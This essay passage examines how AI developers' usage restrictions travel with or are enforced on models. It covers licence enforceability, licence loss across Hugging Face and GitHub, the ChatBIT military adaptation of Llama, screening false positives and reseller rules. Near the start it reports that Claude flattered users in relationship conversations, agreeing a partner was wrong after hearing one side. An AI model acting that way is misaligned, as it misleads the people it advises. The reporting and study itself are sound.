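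In 2026 Anthropic went further and trained its models to give better relationship guidance. It had found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable, in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all guidance conversations. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic created artificial relationship conversations based on situations that had produced sycophancy and used them to train two new models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when tested on relationship guidance. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things had changed too.

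Anthropic still says that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care. But some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that some people use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves for a similar reason. Telling these users to see a professional is reasonable, but it doesn't give them access to one, so they have a strong reason to keep using AI this way regardless of the terms.

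### Lead users or ordinary diffusion?

Lead users adopt a use before many others do and expect a high benefit from it. A few people sought emotional support from ChatGPT before many others did, but every popular use has early adopters, so being early doesn't by itself show that they were lead users.

Some evidence suggests that these were lead users. People who can't get an appointment with a therapist may benefit a lot from a substitute, and some early users published their prompts for others to copy. But asking a chatbot for advice requires almost no development. The need for someone to talk to is also very old, so the early users were not ahead of a trend the way makers of unusually dense circuit boards were. They mainly noticed sooner than others that a new product could meet a familiar need.

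Many people seem to discover personal uses for an AI product on their own after getting used to it. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved on to sensitive topics such as health and mental health. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time, rather than from new users with different interests.

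OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to support this account. It reports that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. It also reports that people sent 50 percent more messages a day. The increase in messages is better evidence that they were using ChatGPT more, because the task count is cumulative and cannot fall, even if someone tries a task once and abandons it.

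The lead-user account fits role-play somewhat better. The r/LocalLLaMA members who wanted models without refusals had a need that commercial services did not meet, and heavy role-play on open-weight models shows that demand extends well beyond their forum. The OpenRouter researchers also found a few unusually loyal groups of early adopters. About 40 percent of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. The researchers think these models solved problems that earlier ones could not. If so, the early adopters would resemble lead users, but the data don't show what they needed or whether anyone copied them.

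On current evidence, ordinary diffusion is the better explanation for people's use of chatbots for emotional support. A test would follow people from their first weeks with a chatbot, measure how badly they needed support, and record whether they invented their own ways of getting it or copied someone else's. If diffusion is the main process, developers can anticipate such uses by watching for small categories that grow as ordinary users gain experience, without having to find exceptional users. They would need to keep the categories and units the same from year to year.

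## Whether use restrictions travel with a model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with its developer, so any restriction on its use has to come with the files. Behavioural-use licences try to ensure this by requiring anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions as well.

Only a minority of models have a behavioural-use licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found licences for almost 650,000. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1 percent and open-source licences for 61.5 percent, presumably of the models that had a licence, since most had none. Some developers have also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model under a behavioural-use licence but its later R1 model under the MIT License, which bans no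 uses. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content*, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has a modified MIT licence.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Meta's Llama 2 and gives the result to a company, which builds it into a website that gives legal advice. The *LLAMA 2 Community License* requires the hobbyist, like anyone who passes on the model or a derivative, to provide a copy of the agreement. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* also requires a notice in every copy and, in some cases, a name for the derivative that begins with "Llama". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has similar terms. Some people do comply. For example, one compressed copy of Llama 2 that a third party put on Hugging Face includes Meta's full licence.

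The company has to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids the unlicensed practice of professions such as law. But it sends its customers only text, not a copy of the model, so it may not have to show them the licence.

It is doubtful whether the customer is a party to any agreement. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) states that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, but someone using a legal-advice website may not know that Llama is involved. The licences also exempt people who receive Llama inside a finished product from the agreement's second section, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. This exemption does not remove the duty to follow the acceptable use policy, which is in the first section.

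The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, requires anyone who distributes the model to include its use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with users. Offering the model as a hosted service counts as distribution. The restrictions include a ban on using the model to provide medical advice.

Both approaches rely on every intermediary to include the licence. If one uploader leaves it out, the next person has no terms to read or accept, and will probably pass the model on without them.

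### Copyright, contracts and remedies

Even a licence that reaches downstream users intact may not be enforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) concluded that many of these terms would probably fail in court under American law.

Henderson and Lemley mainly doubt that copyright protects a model's weights. A copyright licence permits copying that would otherwise be illegal. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the developer can't threaten to withdraw it. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning may apply to training, in which people choose the data and methods but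 an automatic process sets billions of numbers. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect procedures or methods of operation.

One reply is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people rarely read or write it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, similarly describes weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions. European law may protect developers more. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* (2024) is also sceptical about copyright but discusses the European Union's separate database right as another strong candidate for protecting weights. The United States has no such right, so a licence could be enforceable in Europe but not in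 the United States.

A developer that does own copyright in its model may still be unable to enforce a use restriction through copyright law. American courts distinguish a license's conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from its covenants, which are separate promises. Breaking a condition may infringe copyright, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. In a case involving the game company Blizzard, an appeals court held that breaking a license term can infringe copyright only if the term is connected to one of the rights that copyright gives an owner. A ban on using a model for medical advice has little to do with copying, so a court could well treat it as a covenant.

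That leaves contract law, which binds only the people who made the contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, so Meta probably has a contract with them. But people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies hasn't agreed to Meta's terms. Copyright would still apply to that person if it covers model weights, which is why it matters so much whether it does.

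Federal copyright law can also override a state-law contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. Courts disagree about when this happens. The federal appeals court in Chicago has held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and may be enforceable. The federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most likely to be overridden. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive, because a judge could see them as protecting safety or privacy rather than controlling copying.

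Developers who draft these bans therefore face a trade-off. A ban that has less to do with copying is more likely to survive as a contract term but harder to enforce through copyright, and only copyright can be enforced against people who never agreed to the terms.

It is also unclear what a developer would win by suing. Courts usually award contract damages to make up for a loss, and Meta would struggle to calculate its loss when a stranger used a free model to write disinformation. A court order to stop the misuse would be more useful, but only if the developer could find the person responsible.

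When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a ban on harmful use, despite obvious opportunities. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences almost universally prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued website operators over such images. Meta sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. Developers may also hold back because they train models on material collected from other companies' websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, and a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could be very expensive for them.

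Henderson and Lemley think that very specific bans might be enforceable against a person who had accepted them, especially in courts that seldom let copyright law override a contract. But they would rather legislators banned harmful uses directly, partly because a company's terms may not serve the public. For example, a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis could do more harm than good.

A statute can also support a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a hidden label in generated content and to make their licensees keep the labelling function. A developer that knows a licensee has removed that function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The Act imposes that duty to stop directly, so the duty doesn't depend entirely on whether the developer's licence is valid. Henderson and Lemley still doubt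 that these rules will achieve much with open models.

### How often applications drop the terms

These legal questions matter less if the terms disappear before anyone can enforce them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected licence information for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then looked for applications that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.

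The researchers searched GitHub for Python files that contained the models' names. They checked that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. (The paper gives the same number of repositories before and after this check, so it's unclear how many the check removed.) They then used software to scan each repository for licences, sorted the licences into categories, and used a compatibility table to decide whether each application's licence conflicted with its model's.

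The study found licence conflicts in 128,568 of the 362,424 model-to-application links it could classify, or 35.5 percent. In 84.9 percent of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence (the category that includes behavioural-use licences) and the application had a permissive one such as the MIT License. Only 0.4 percent of applications kept the machine-learning licence of the model they used.

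However, a permissive licence on an application doesn't prove that anyone is using the model for something forbidden. Suppose a programmer writes a short program that downloads Llama from Hugging Face and uses it to translate restaurant menus, then publishes the code under the MIT License. Meta's policy doesn't forbid translating menus. The MIT License covers only the programmer's own code, and the weights stay on Hugging Face under Meta's terms.

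Jewitt and colleagues count this as a violation because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. That reading is reasonable for applications that include the weights, but more debatable for those that only contain code to download them. The study doesn't separate the two, and many of the repositories probably contain no weights, since the researchers identified models by the names that programs use to load them.

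The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on this rule. Two other compatibility tables, which Jewitt and colleagues consider inadequate for AI, flagged only 3.2 and 1.1 percent of model-to-application steps. Without conflicts between a machine-learning licence and a permissive one, the 35.5 percent falls to about 5 percent. The scan also found nearly four licences per repository on average, so some conflicts may involve a bundled software library rather than the application itself.

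The study is stronger evidence that people overlook the bans. A company that finds a useful application with an MIT licence may reasonably assume it can use every part of the application for any purpose. To learn otherwise, it would have to notice which model the code loads and look up that model's licence.

### Loss over successive steps

Terms can disappear at more than one step on the way to an application. Jewitt and colleagues also measured the earlier step, from a dataset to a model trained on it. The last column of the table below gives the product of the two rates.

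| Licence category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application | Kept through both steps, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% | 76% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Share-alike (changes must keep similar terms) | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.07% |

Non-commercial licences are the most similar of these to behavioural-use licences because they restrict what people may do. If 1,000 paths from dataset to model to application started with a non-commercial licence, about 207 would still have that licence at the model and about 14 would still have it at the application.

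This calculation assumes that applications keep a restriction at the same rate whether the model inherited it from a dataset or its developer chose it. But researchers who respect a dataset's terms may share their models mostly with others who do the same, in which case more than 1.4 percent would survive. The calculation also ignores applications that restore a restriction after the model's developer has dropped it.

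Even if people kept the terms much more often than they do now, long chains would still tend to lose them. If people kept them 90 percent of the time at each step, the terms would survive five steps 59 percent of the time. Some models on Hugging Face are many more than five generations from the original, though Jewitt and colleagues didn't measure the losses between one generation and the next.

### Missing licence texts

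A model's page may name a licence without including the text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found the full text in only 4.2 percent. By contrast, 91.9 percent of the applications built on them included the text of their own licence.

Large organisations were no more careful. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both the licence text and a copyright notice. The researchers suggest that website design explains much of the difference between GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, whereas Hugging Face asks for a label in the model card.

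When a model had both the text and a notice, the application included the notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75 percent). As in the earlier study, some of these applications may not redistribute the model, so they may not have been required to include the notice.

This audit left out behavioural-use licences, which may do better. Meta, for example, makes people accept its terms before downloading from the official page. But a missing licence text matters more for these licences. People know roughly what an MIT licence allows from its name, but they have to read Llama 2's long licence to find out what it forbids.

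### What happened with software licences

Programmers tried to restrict the uses of software long before AI models became popular. In the early 2000s Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added one sentence to the MIT License: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford later recalled in a talk that a lawyer from IBM had asked for an exception because the company could not vouch for its customers. He gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil. The clause inconvenienced careful organisations and had no obvious effect on people who intended harm. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation stopped allowing its projects to include code under this licence.

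Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, first published in 2019, forbids people to use the software it covers to violate human rights. Few widely used projects adopted it, partly because it conflicts with a basic rule of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict use in a particular field, whether that field is medicine or weapons manufacturing. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural-use licences also conflict with the freedom to run software for any purpose.

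The GNU General Public License (GPL) shows that licence terms can travel with software. It lets people use a program for any purpose, but anyone who distributes a modified version must provide its source code under the same licence. In 2004 a Munich court upheld an order against the network-equipment company Sitecom, which had distributed GPL software without meeting the terms. An American appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008 that the terms of a different open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions. In 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL.

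The GPL is easier to enforce than a behavioural-use licence. Programmers write the code, so copyright clearly protects it. The duty to share source code applies when someone distributes copies, which copyright controls. Everyone who receives the program automatically gets a licence from the original author, so the author doesn't need an unbroken series of contracts. An investigator can often prove a breach by examining the product.

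A developer who bans using a model for disinformation could copy the automatic licence but would have none of the other advantages. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for checking whether people obey behavioural-use licences "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code in a project but are much worse at showing what people do with it. The researchers suggest public forums for reporting violations, and fingerprints or watermarks that would identify a model or its output. A fingerprint or watermark might prove that someone used Llama to write a text, but a person would still have to judge whether the text was disinformation.

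The GPL also benefited from programmers who cared enough about it to take companies to court, and they won several cases. Even after decades of practice, only 25.3 percent of applications in the 2025 audit kept the licence when they used a model under the GPL or a similar licence, compared with 0.4 percent for machine-learning licences.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's policy for Llama bans military use. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions built from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that two of their three institutions were part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers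 trained ChatBIT on 100,000 military dialogues, and the paper did not specify what the army would use it for.

Reuters brought the paper to wider attention that November in a story that Dawn republished as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", as quoted in Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*.

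It isn't certain which licence terms applied, because The Decoder describes the base model as Llama-13B while Ghanaian Times names Llama 2 13B. Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, and somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. If the Chinese researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to any terms. If they accepted the Llama 2 terms, Meta had a contract but no realistic prospect of enforcing it against a military institution in China.

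Meta had explicitly banned this use, so the failure was not due to vague wording. The public found out because the researchers described their work in a paper, and a team that did not publish could have gone unnoticed. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in an interview carried by Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that he saw no way to keep China out of "the cookie jar". The Singaporean research institute RSIS (2025) also pointed out that people can modify a released model for military purposes regardless of the policy.

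ChatBIT's practical importance is easy to exaggerate. It was a small model even then, and the existence of a research paper doesn't show that soldiers used it. The researchers claimed it was about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then a leading model, but that figure comes from their own tests.

Within days of the story, Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security. This relaxed the rule for organisations that wanted Meta's permission, but Meta still had no way to take the model back from the researchers in China.

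### Companies that read the licence

Chinese military researchers are an extreme case. Companies may obey even a licence that no court would enforce because, as Klyman argues, their lawyers dislike risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes the licence as the first legal issue that many organisations face with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. It warns that these licences are increasingly customised and may impose much more than a duty to give credit.

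Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users who want to avoid a long lawsuit may comply with the terms. They also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should honour contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Legal uncertainty helps the developer when the user is a cautious company, because a lawyer who can't tell whether a ban is valid will often recommend obeying it.

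Licences can also set norms among developers. McDuff and colleagues built a website that generates behavioural-use licences from 10 compulsory bans and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months with little publicity. Bans in different companies' licences often have similar wording, which suggests some agreement on what people should not do with AI. But users of the website seldom chose optional bans on activities that could cause death or injury. McDuff and colleagues think these users found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

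Norms can be powerful even when no court enforces them. Some AI researchers describe training a model on a competitor's output as "stealing", and one reportedly resigned from Google over it, though Google denied having trained on a competitor's output. But this norm supports bans on such training, the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley consider least enforceable and worst for the public. Terms can also deter the wrong people. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so it may discourage a university from testing how easily they can be removed without stopping a criminal from removing them.

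Companies with legal departments don't always comply either. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a less authoritative source than the law firms, reports that in March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file, and the coding company Cursor released a feature based on Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Neither incident involved a banned use, but giving credit takes a company almost no effort, so it is a fairly easy test of whether companies follow licences.

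The evidence that licences restrain companies consists mostly of lawyers' advice, not counts of projects that companies changed or abandoned. Such counts would also be hard to interpret, because a company whose lawyers object to the Llama licence can build the same product with a model under the MIT License. The ban would then have changed only which model the company uses.

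## Detecting and sanctioning breaches on hosted models

A developer that hosts its model can screen requests and close accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on a licence distributed with the model. But the developer mostly sees text, and many of its rules depend on facts that the text doesn't contain.

### From accepting the terms to losing an account

Enforcement starts when a customer signs up. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which incorporate the company's usage policies, bind anyone who signs up. Anyone signing for an organisation must also confirm that they have the authority to bind it. OpenAI then knows who the customer claims to be, but usually not what they will build, because it no longer requires developers to register their applications.

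Some rules depend on who the customer is. Anthropic bars use of Claude from regions it doesn't support, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that the bar also covers companies controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in those regions. Anthropic can't learn who owns a company from its prompts, so it needs another source for that information.

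The developer next screens the traffic, mostly with software. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes two methods for finding child sexual abuse material in uploads. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so it is very reliable but can't detect new ones. A classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories, can detect new material but makes more mistakes. Developers have to rely on classifiers for most bans in a usage policy, because there is no comparable library of known violations to match against.

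Software can also block a response while the user waits. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. This allows the company to block responses on weaker evidence than it would require for a ban, because mistakenly withholding an answer does less harm than a mistaken ban, which can shut down a business.

Neither method reveals the user's purpose. Anthropic's policy permits people to look for security flaws in a computer system only if its owner has authorised them. Authorised and unauthorised users could send identical requests, just as security testers and criminals both use Cobalt Strike. The policy's ban on tracking people similarly depends on whether they have consented.

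Other rules cover what deployers do with the output after it leaves the developer's servers. A deployer that uses Claude for medical advice must tell the patient that it used AI. An insurer may pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without human review, but a qualified person must review any recommendation to reject a claim. Anthropic can see what Claude recommended, but not what the insurer told the customer or whether anyone reviewed the rejection.

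When software flags an account, a reviewer can look for a pattern across several conversations, which often reveals more than a single request. The reviewer may also need to know what the customer's contract allows, because a request that is a breach from one account can be legitimate from another. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that permissions in existing agreements still apply.

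Anthropic deals with some of these cases in advance by letting people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply to verification programmes that adjust the safeguards for them. A company can check an applicant's employer much more easily than infer intentions from a prompt, although a verified professional may still misuse the access.

If a reviewer decides that a customer broke the rules, Anthropic can warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and both companies accept appeals. Closing an account can't retrieve what the model has already written, such as a fraudulent letter.

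### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose one user in a thousand breaks a rule, and screening software flags 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, the software flags 90 of the 100 violators and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate users. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged users, or about 8 percent, have broken the rule.

If p is the share of users who are violators, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged users who are violators is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When violators are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate.

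| Violators | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged per 100,000 | Violators among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,002 | 0.18% |

The last row uses a real estimate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that violated the company's election rules in about 0.002 percent of them, or one in 50,000. At that rate, about one in every 560 flags from the software in the example would be correct.

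That estimate covers a single policy area and counts conversations rather than people. Someone who breaks a rule probably has many conversations, so the share of users who ever break it could be much higher. The estimate is also based on only five conversations (0.002 percent of 250,000), so a few errors in sorting conversations could double it or reduce it to almost nothing.

Human review helps, but it is slow. At ten minutes a case, the 1,089 flagged users in the first row would take about 180 hours to review. If the reviewers judged 95 percent of cases correctly, they would confirm about 86 of the 90 violators and wrongly confirm about 50 legitimate users. More than a third of the users sanctioned would still be legitimate. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is optimistic when both judgments are based on the same ambiguous text.

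A very large service could not review every case like this. With 800 million users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience at the start of 2026, the same rates would mean about 8.7 million people flagged. The service would have to reserve human review for the most serious cases and automate decisions on the rest.

The certainty a developer needs depends on the sanction and the harm. Closing every flagged account in the first row would exclude about 11 legitimate users for each violator. That might be justified to stop someone developing a biological weapon, but not to stop a student cheating on an essay. A mistaken warning does little harm, so a developer can send one on much weaker evidence, though warnings also alert real violators that their activity has been noticed.

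False alarms affect some legitimate users more than others. A nurse who asks about fatal doses or a novelist who writes about a kidnapping is much more likely to trigger one than somebody planning a holiday. Lead users also typically have unusual professional needs, so a developer that screens too aggressively could drive away some of the people whose adaptations would best indicate future demand.

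### What enforcement figures show

Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These figures are easy to misread, but they are more informative than the high-level descriptions of enforcement that most developers gave in the transparency reports Klyman discussed.

The reversals amount to 3.3 percent of appeals and 0.12 percent of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.12 percent, because people banned by mistake may switch to another company's model instead of appealing, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. Still, few reversals would be expected if most bans rested on clear evidence. An independent review of a random sample of closed accounts would be a better test than appeals.

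The total also covers much more than forbidden uses. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its consumer and commercial terms or its regional restrictions, and it doesn't report these bans separately. The report doesn't give the number of accounts that software flagged, the number of warnings, or how many bans affected deployers rather than individuals. Readers can't work out from these figures how often people repurpose Claude for something the policy forbids, or what share of those people Anthropic catches.

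Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic passed information to authorities and other firms where it thought this was appropriate.

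The cases are good evidence that a host can uncover organised misuse, including by suspected state-sponsored groups. They can't show how often hosts do so, because the report can include only operations that were detected. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical.

### Services that pass on other people's requests

Many requests reach a developer through intermediaries, including model routers such as OpenRouter. A router's customers may share a single access key, so they look like one caller to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

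The developer can still screen each request, but it loses much of the context. A hundred suspicious questions could come from one determined person or from a hundred curious ones. Sanctions also become cruder. If a router has 100,000 users and 100 of them break the rules, closing its account also cuts off the 99,900 who didn't. A developer will hesitate to do that, especially when the router is a large customer.

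Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's usage policies have required any service to get the company's review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that the company named model routers and AI gateways as examples. Approved providers must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and must investigate and act on suspected misuse.

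Providers must also coordinate enforcement, though accounts of this requirement differ. EconoTimes describes providers aligning enforcement across their services, while Huxiu takes it to mean that a user banned from one platform should not be able to use another. The second version would be far more powerful, but it would require competing platforms to recognise the same person, which raises privacy questions.

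Huxiu also describes an identifier called Safety ID, which customers can send to help OpenAI distinguish their end users without learning who they are. OpenAI can then act against one of a router's users without affecting the rest, but only if the router gives each user a stable identifier. OpenAI still can't tell from an identifier why someone made a request.

An app doesn't need approval just because it builds a model into its own functions, although OpenAI's other rules still apply. For example, a medical scribe app that uses a hosted model to write notes would normally be exempt. The exemption is practical, because reviewing every app would bring back the approval process OpenAI abandoned in 2022. But it also means the new rule does little about most repurposing by deployers, which happens inside apps.

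The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw. A tutoring app that only answers algebra questions clearly uses the model for its own function, but an app that adds a logo and a short system prompt, then lets people type anything, gives them close to direct access.

The rule shifts part of the detection work to the intermediaries. They earn money from usage, so they may be reluctant to ban paying customers, but losing OpenAI's approval could cost them much more. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which had more than 2 million users by early July 2026. Its anonymous payments and blockchain logins conflict with a duty to investigate users, so Huxiu expects it to make major changes or give up OpenAI's models. Some of those users may have had good reasons for wanting anonymity.

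OpenAI may have commercial as well as safety reasons for the rule. A Huxiu commentator infers that unofficial resellers undercut OpenAI's prices, and that requiring approval could protect large routers such as OpenRouter from smaller competitors.

Unofficial services may also give customers a different model from the one they paid for. According to Huxiu, the academic audit *Real Money, Fake Models* found that these services failed 45.83 percent of tests meant to confirm a model's identity. A developer could then be blamed for an answer that its model never produced, and it would have no record of the request in its logs.

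Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale of Claude and applies its usage policy to the customers of authorised resellers, but it still needs the reseller's help to find out which customers broke the policy. OpenAI makes that help a condition of access. By early December 2026, OpenAI's requirement had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to judge how many services would seek approval or how strictly OpenAI would treat them.

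### Policies learn from use, but usually afterwards

Monitoring also reveals uses that a developer's policy failed to anticipate. Anthropic published a new version of its policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the changes drew on misuse the company had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. State media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

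The new policy's section on deceptive campaigns forbids, among other things, creating networks of supposedly independent sites to mislead search engines and AI systems. Few people would have thought to list this use before AI systems became a common way to look things up. A developer that monitors its service can add such a use to its policy once it appears.

The update also shows how far a written policy can lag behind misuse. The previous revision, announced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), took effect in September 2025. If Anthropic had first seen a new kind of misuse that December, explicit wording about it would not have applied until eleven months later.

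In this case the delay probably did little harm. Anthropic says that its policy already prohibited the deceptive campaigns, but that the relevant rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It had also disrupted the operations before rewriting the policy. Broad rules covered uses that nobody had described in detail, which is an argument for having such rules, even if deployers find them hard to interpret.

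Clearer wording is most useful to deployers who want to comply. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) advised product teams that customers and their own lawyers could now hold them to rules that the policy spells out. Moving the ban on fake news sites to a new section is unlikely to deter a propaganda office that already knew its sites were forbidden.

Other parts of the update add new requirements. If Claude's output controls potentially dangerous equipment without human approval, a qualified person must now be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed and force must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model. Programmers were applying AI models to such equipment well before Anthropic added these controls. For example, the driving project DriveVLM was already on GitHub.

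Developers also remove restrictions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and taken journalism off its list of high-risk uses. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning, so the same campaign software may be allowed under one developer's policy but not under another's.

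OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. The earliest clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet and Instagram generators. The current policy bans spam and deceit but doesn't mention such generators, and writing social media posts with AI is now ordinary. A prohibited use can become normal within a few years, so a breach of an old policy isn't necessarily evidence of harm.

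Monitoring helps a developer improve its rules on conspicuous misuse more than its rules on careless use by otherwise respectable deployers. Anthropic added new wording because it found fake news networks. But a careless clinic's requests may look just like a careful one's, so they give the company no reason to revise its rules.

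## When a powerful deployer rejects the terms

A developer can close a student's account and lose almost nothing. It has much less power over a customer that can easily buy elsewhere, and a government can also punish a supplier in ways that other customers can't. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to two restrictions on the use of Claude. The department refused them and declared the company a risk to national security. Unlike the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama, the department was a paying customer and said openly what terms it wanted.

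### Two bans that Anthropic could not enforce

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

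The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which uses weapons that can kill without a person deciding to.

Anthropic could not technically enforce these bans or see how the department used Claude. Software on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic's visibility into Claude Gov was therefore closer to what a developer has with an open-weight model than with a normal hosted one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a June 2026 interview that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such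 use would not have broken either ban.

### From the memorandum to the designation

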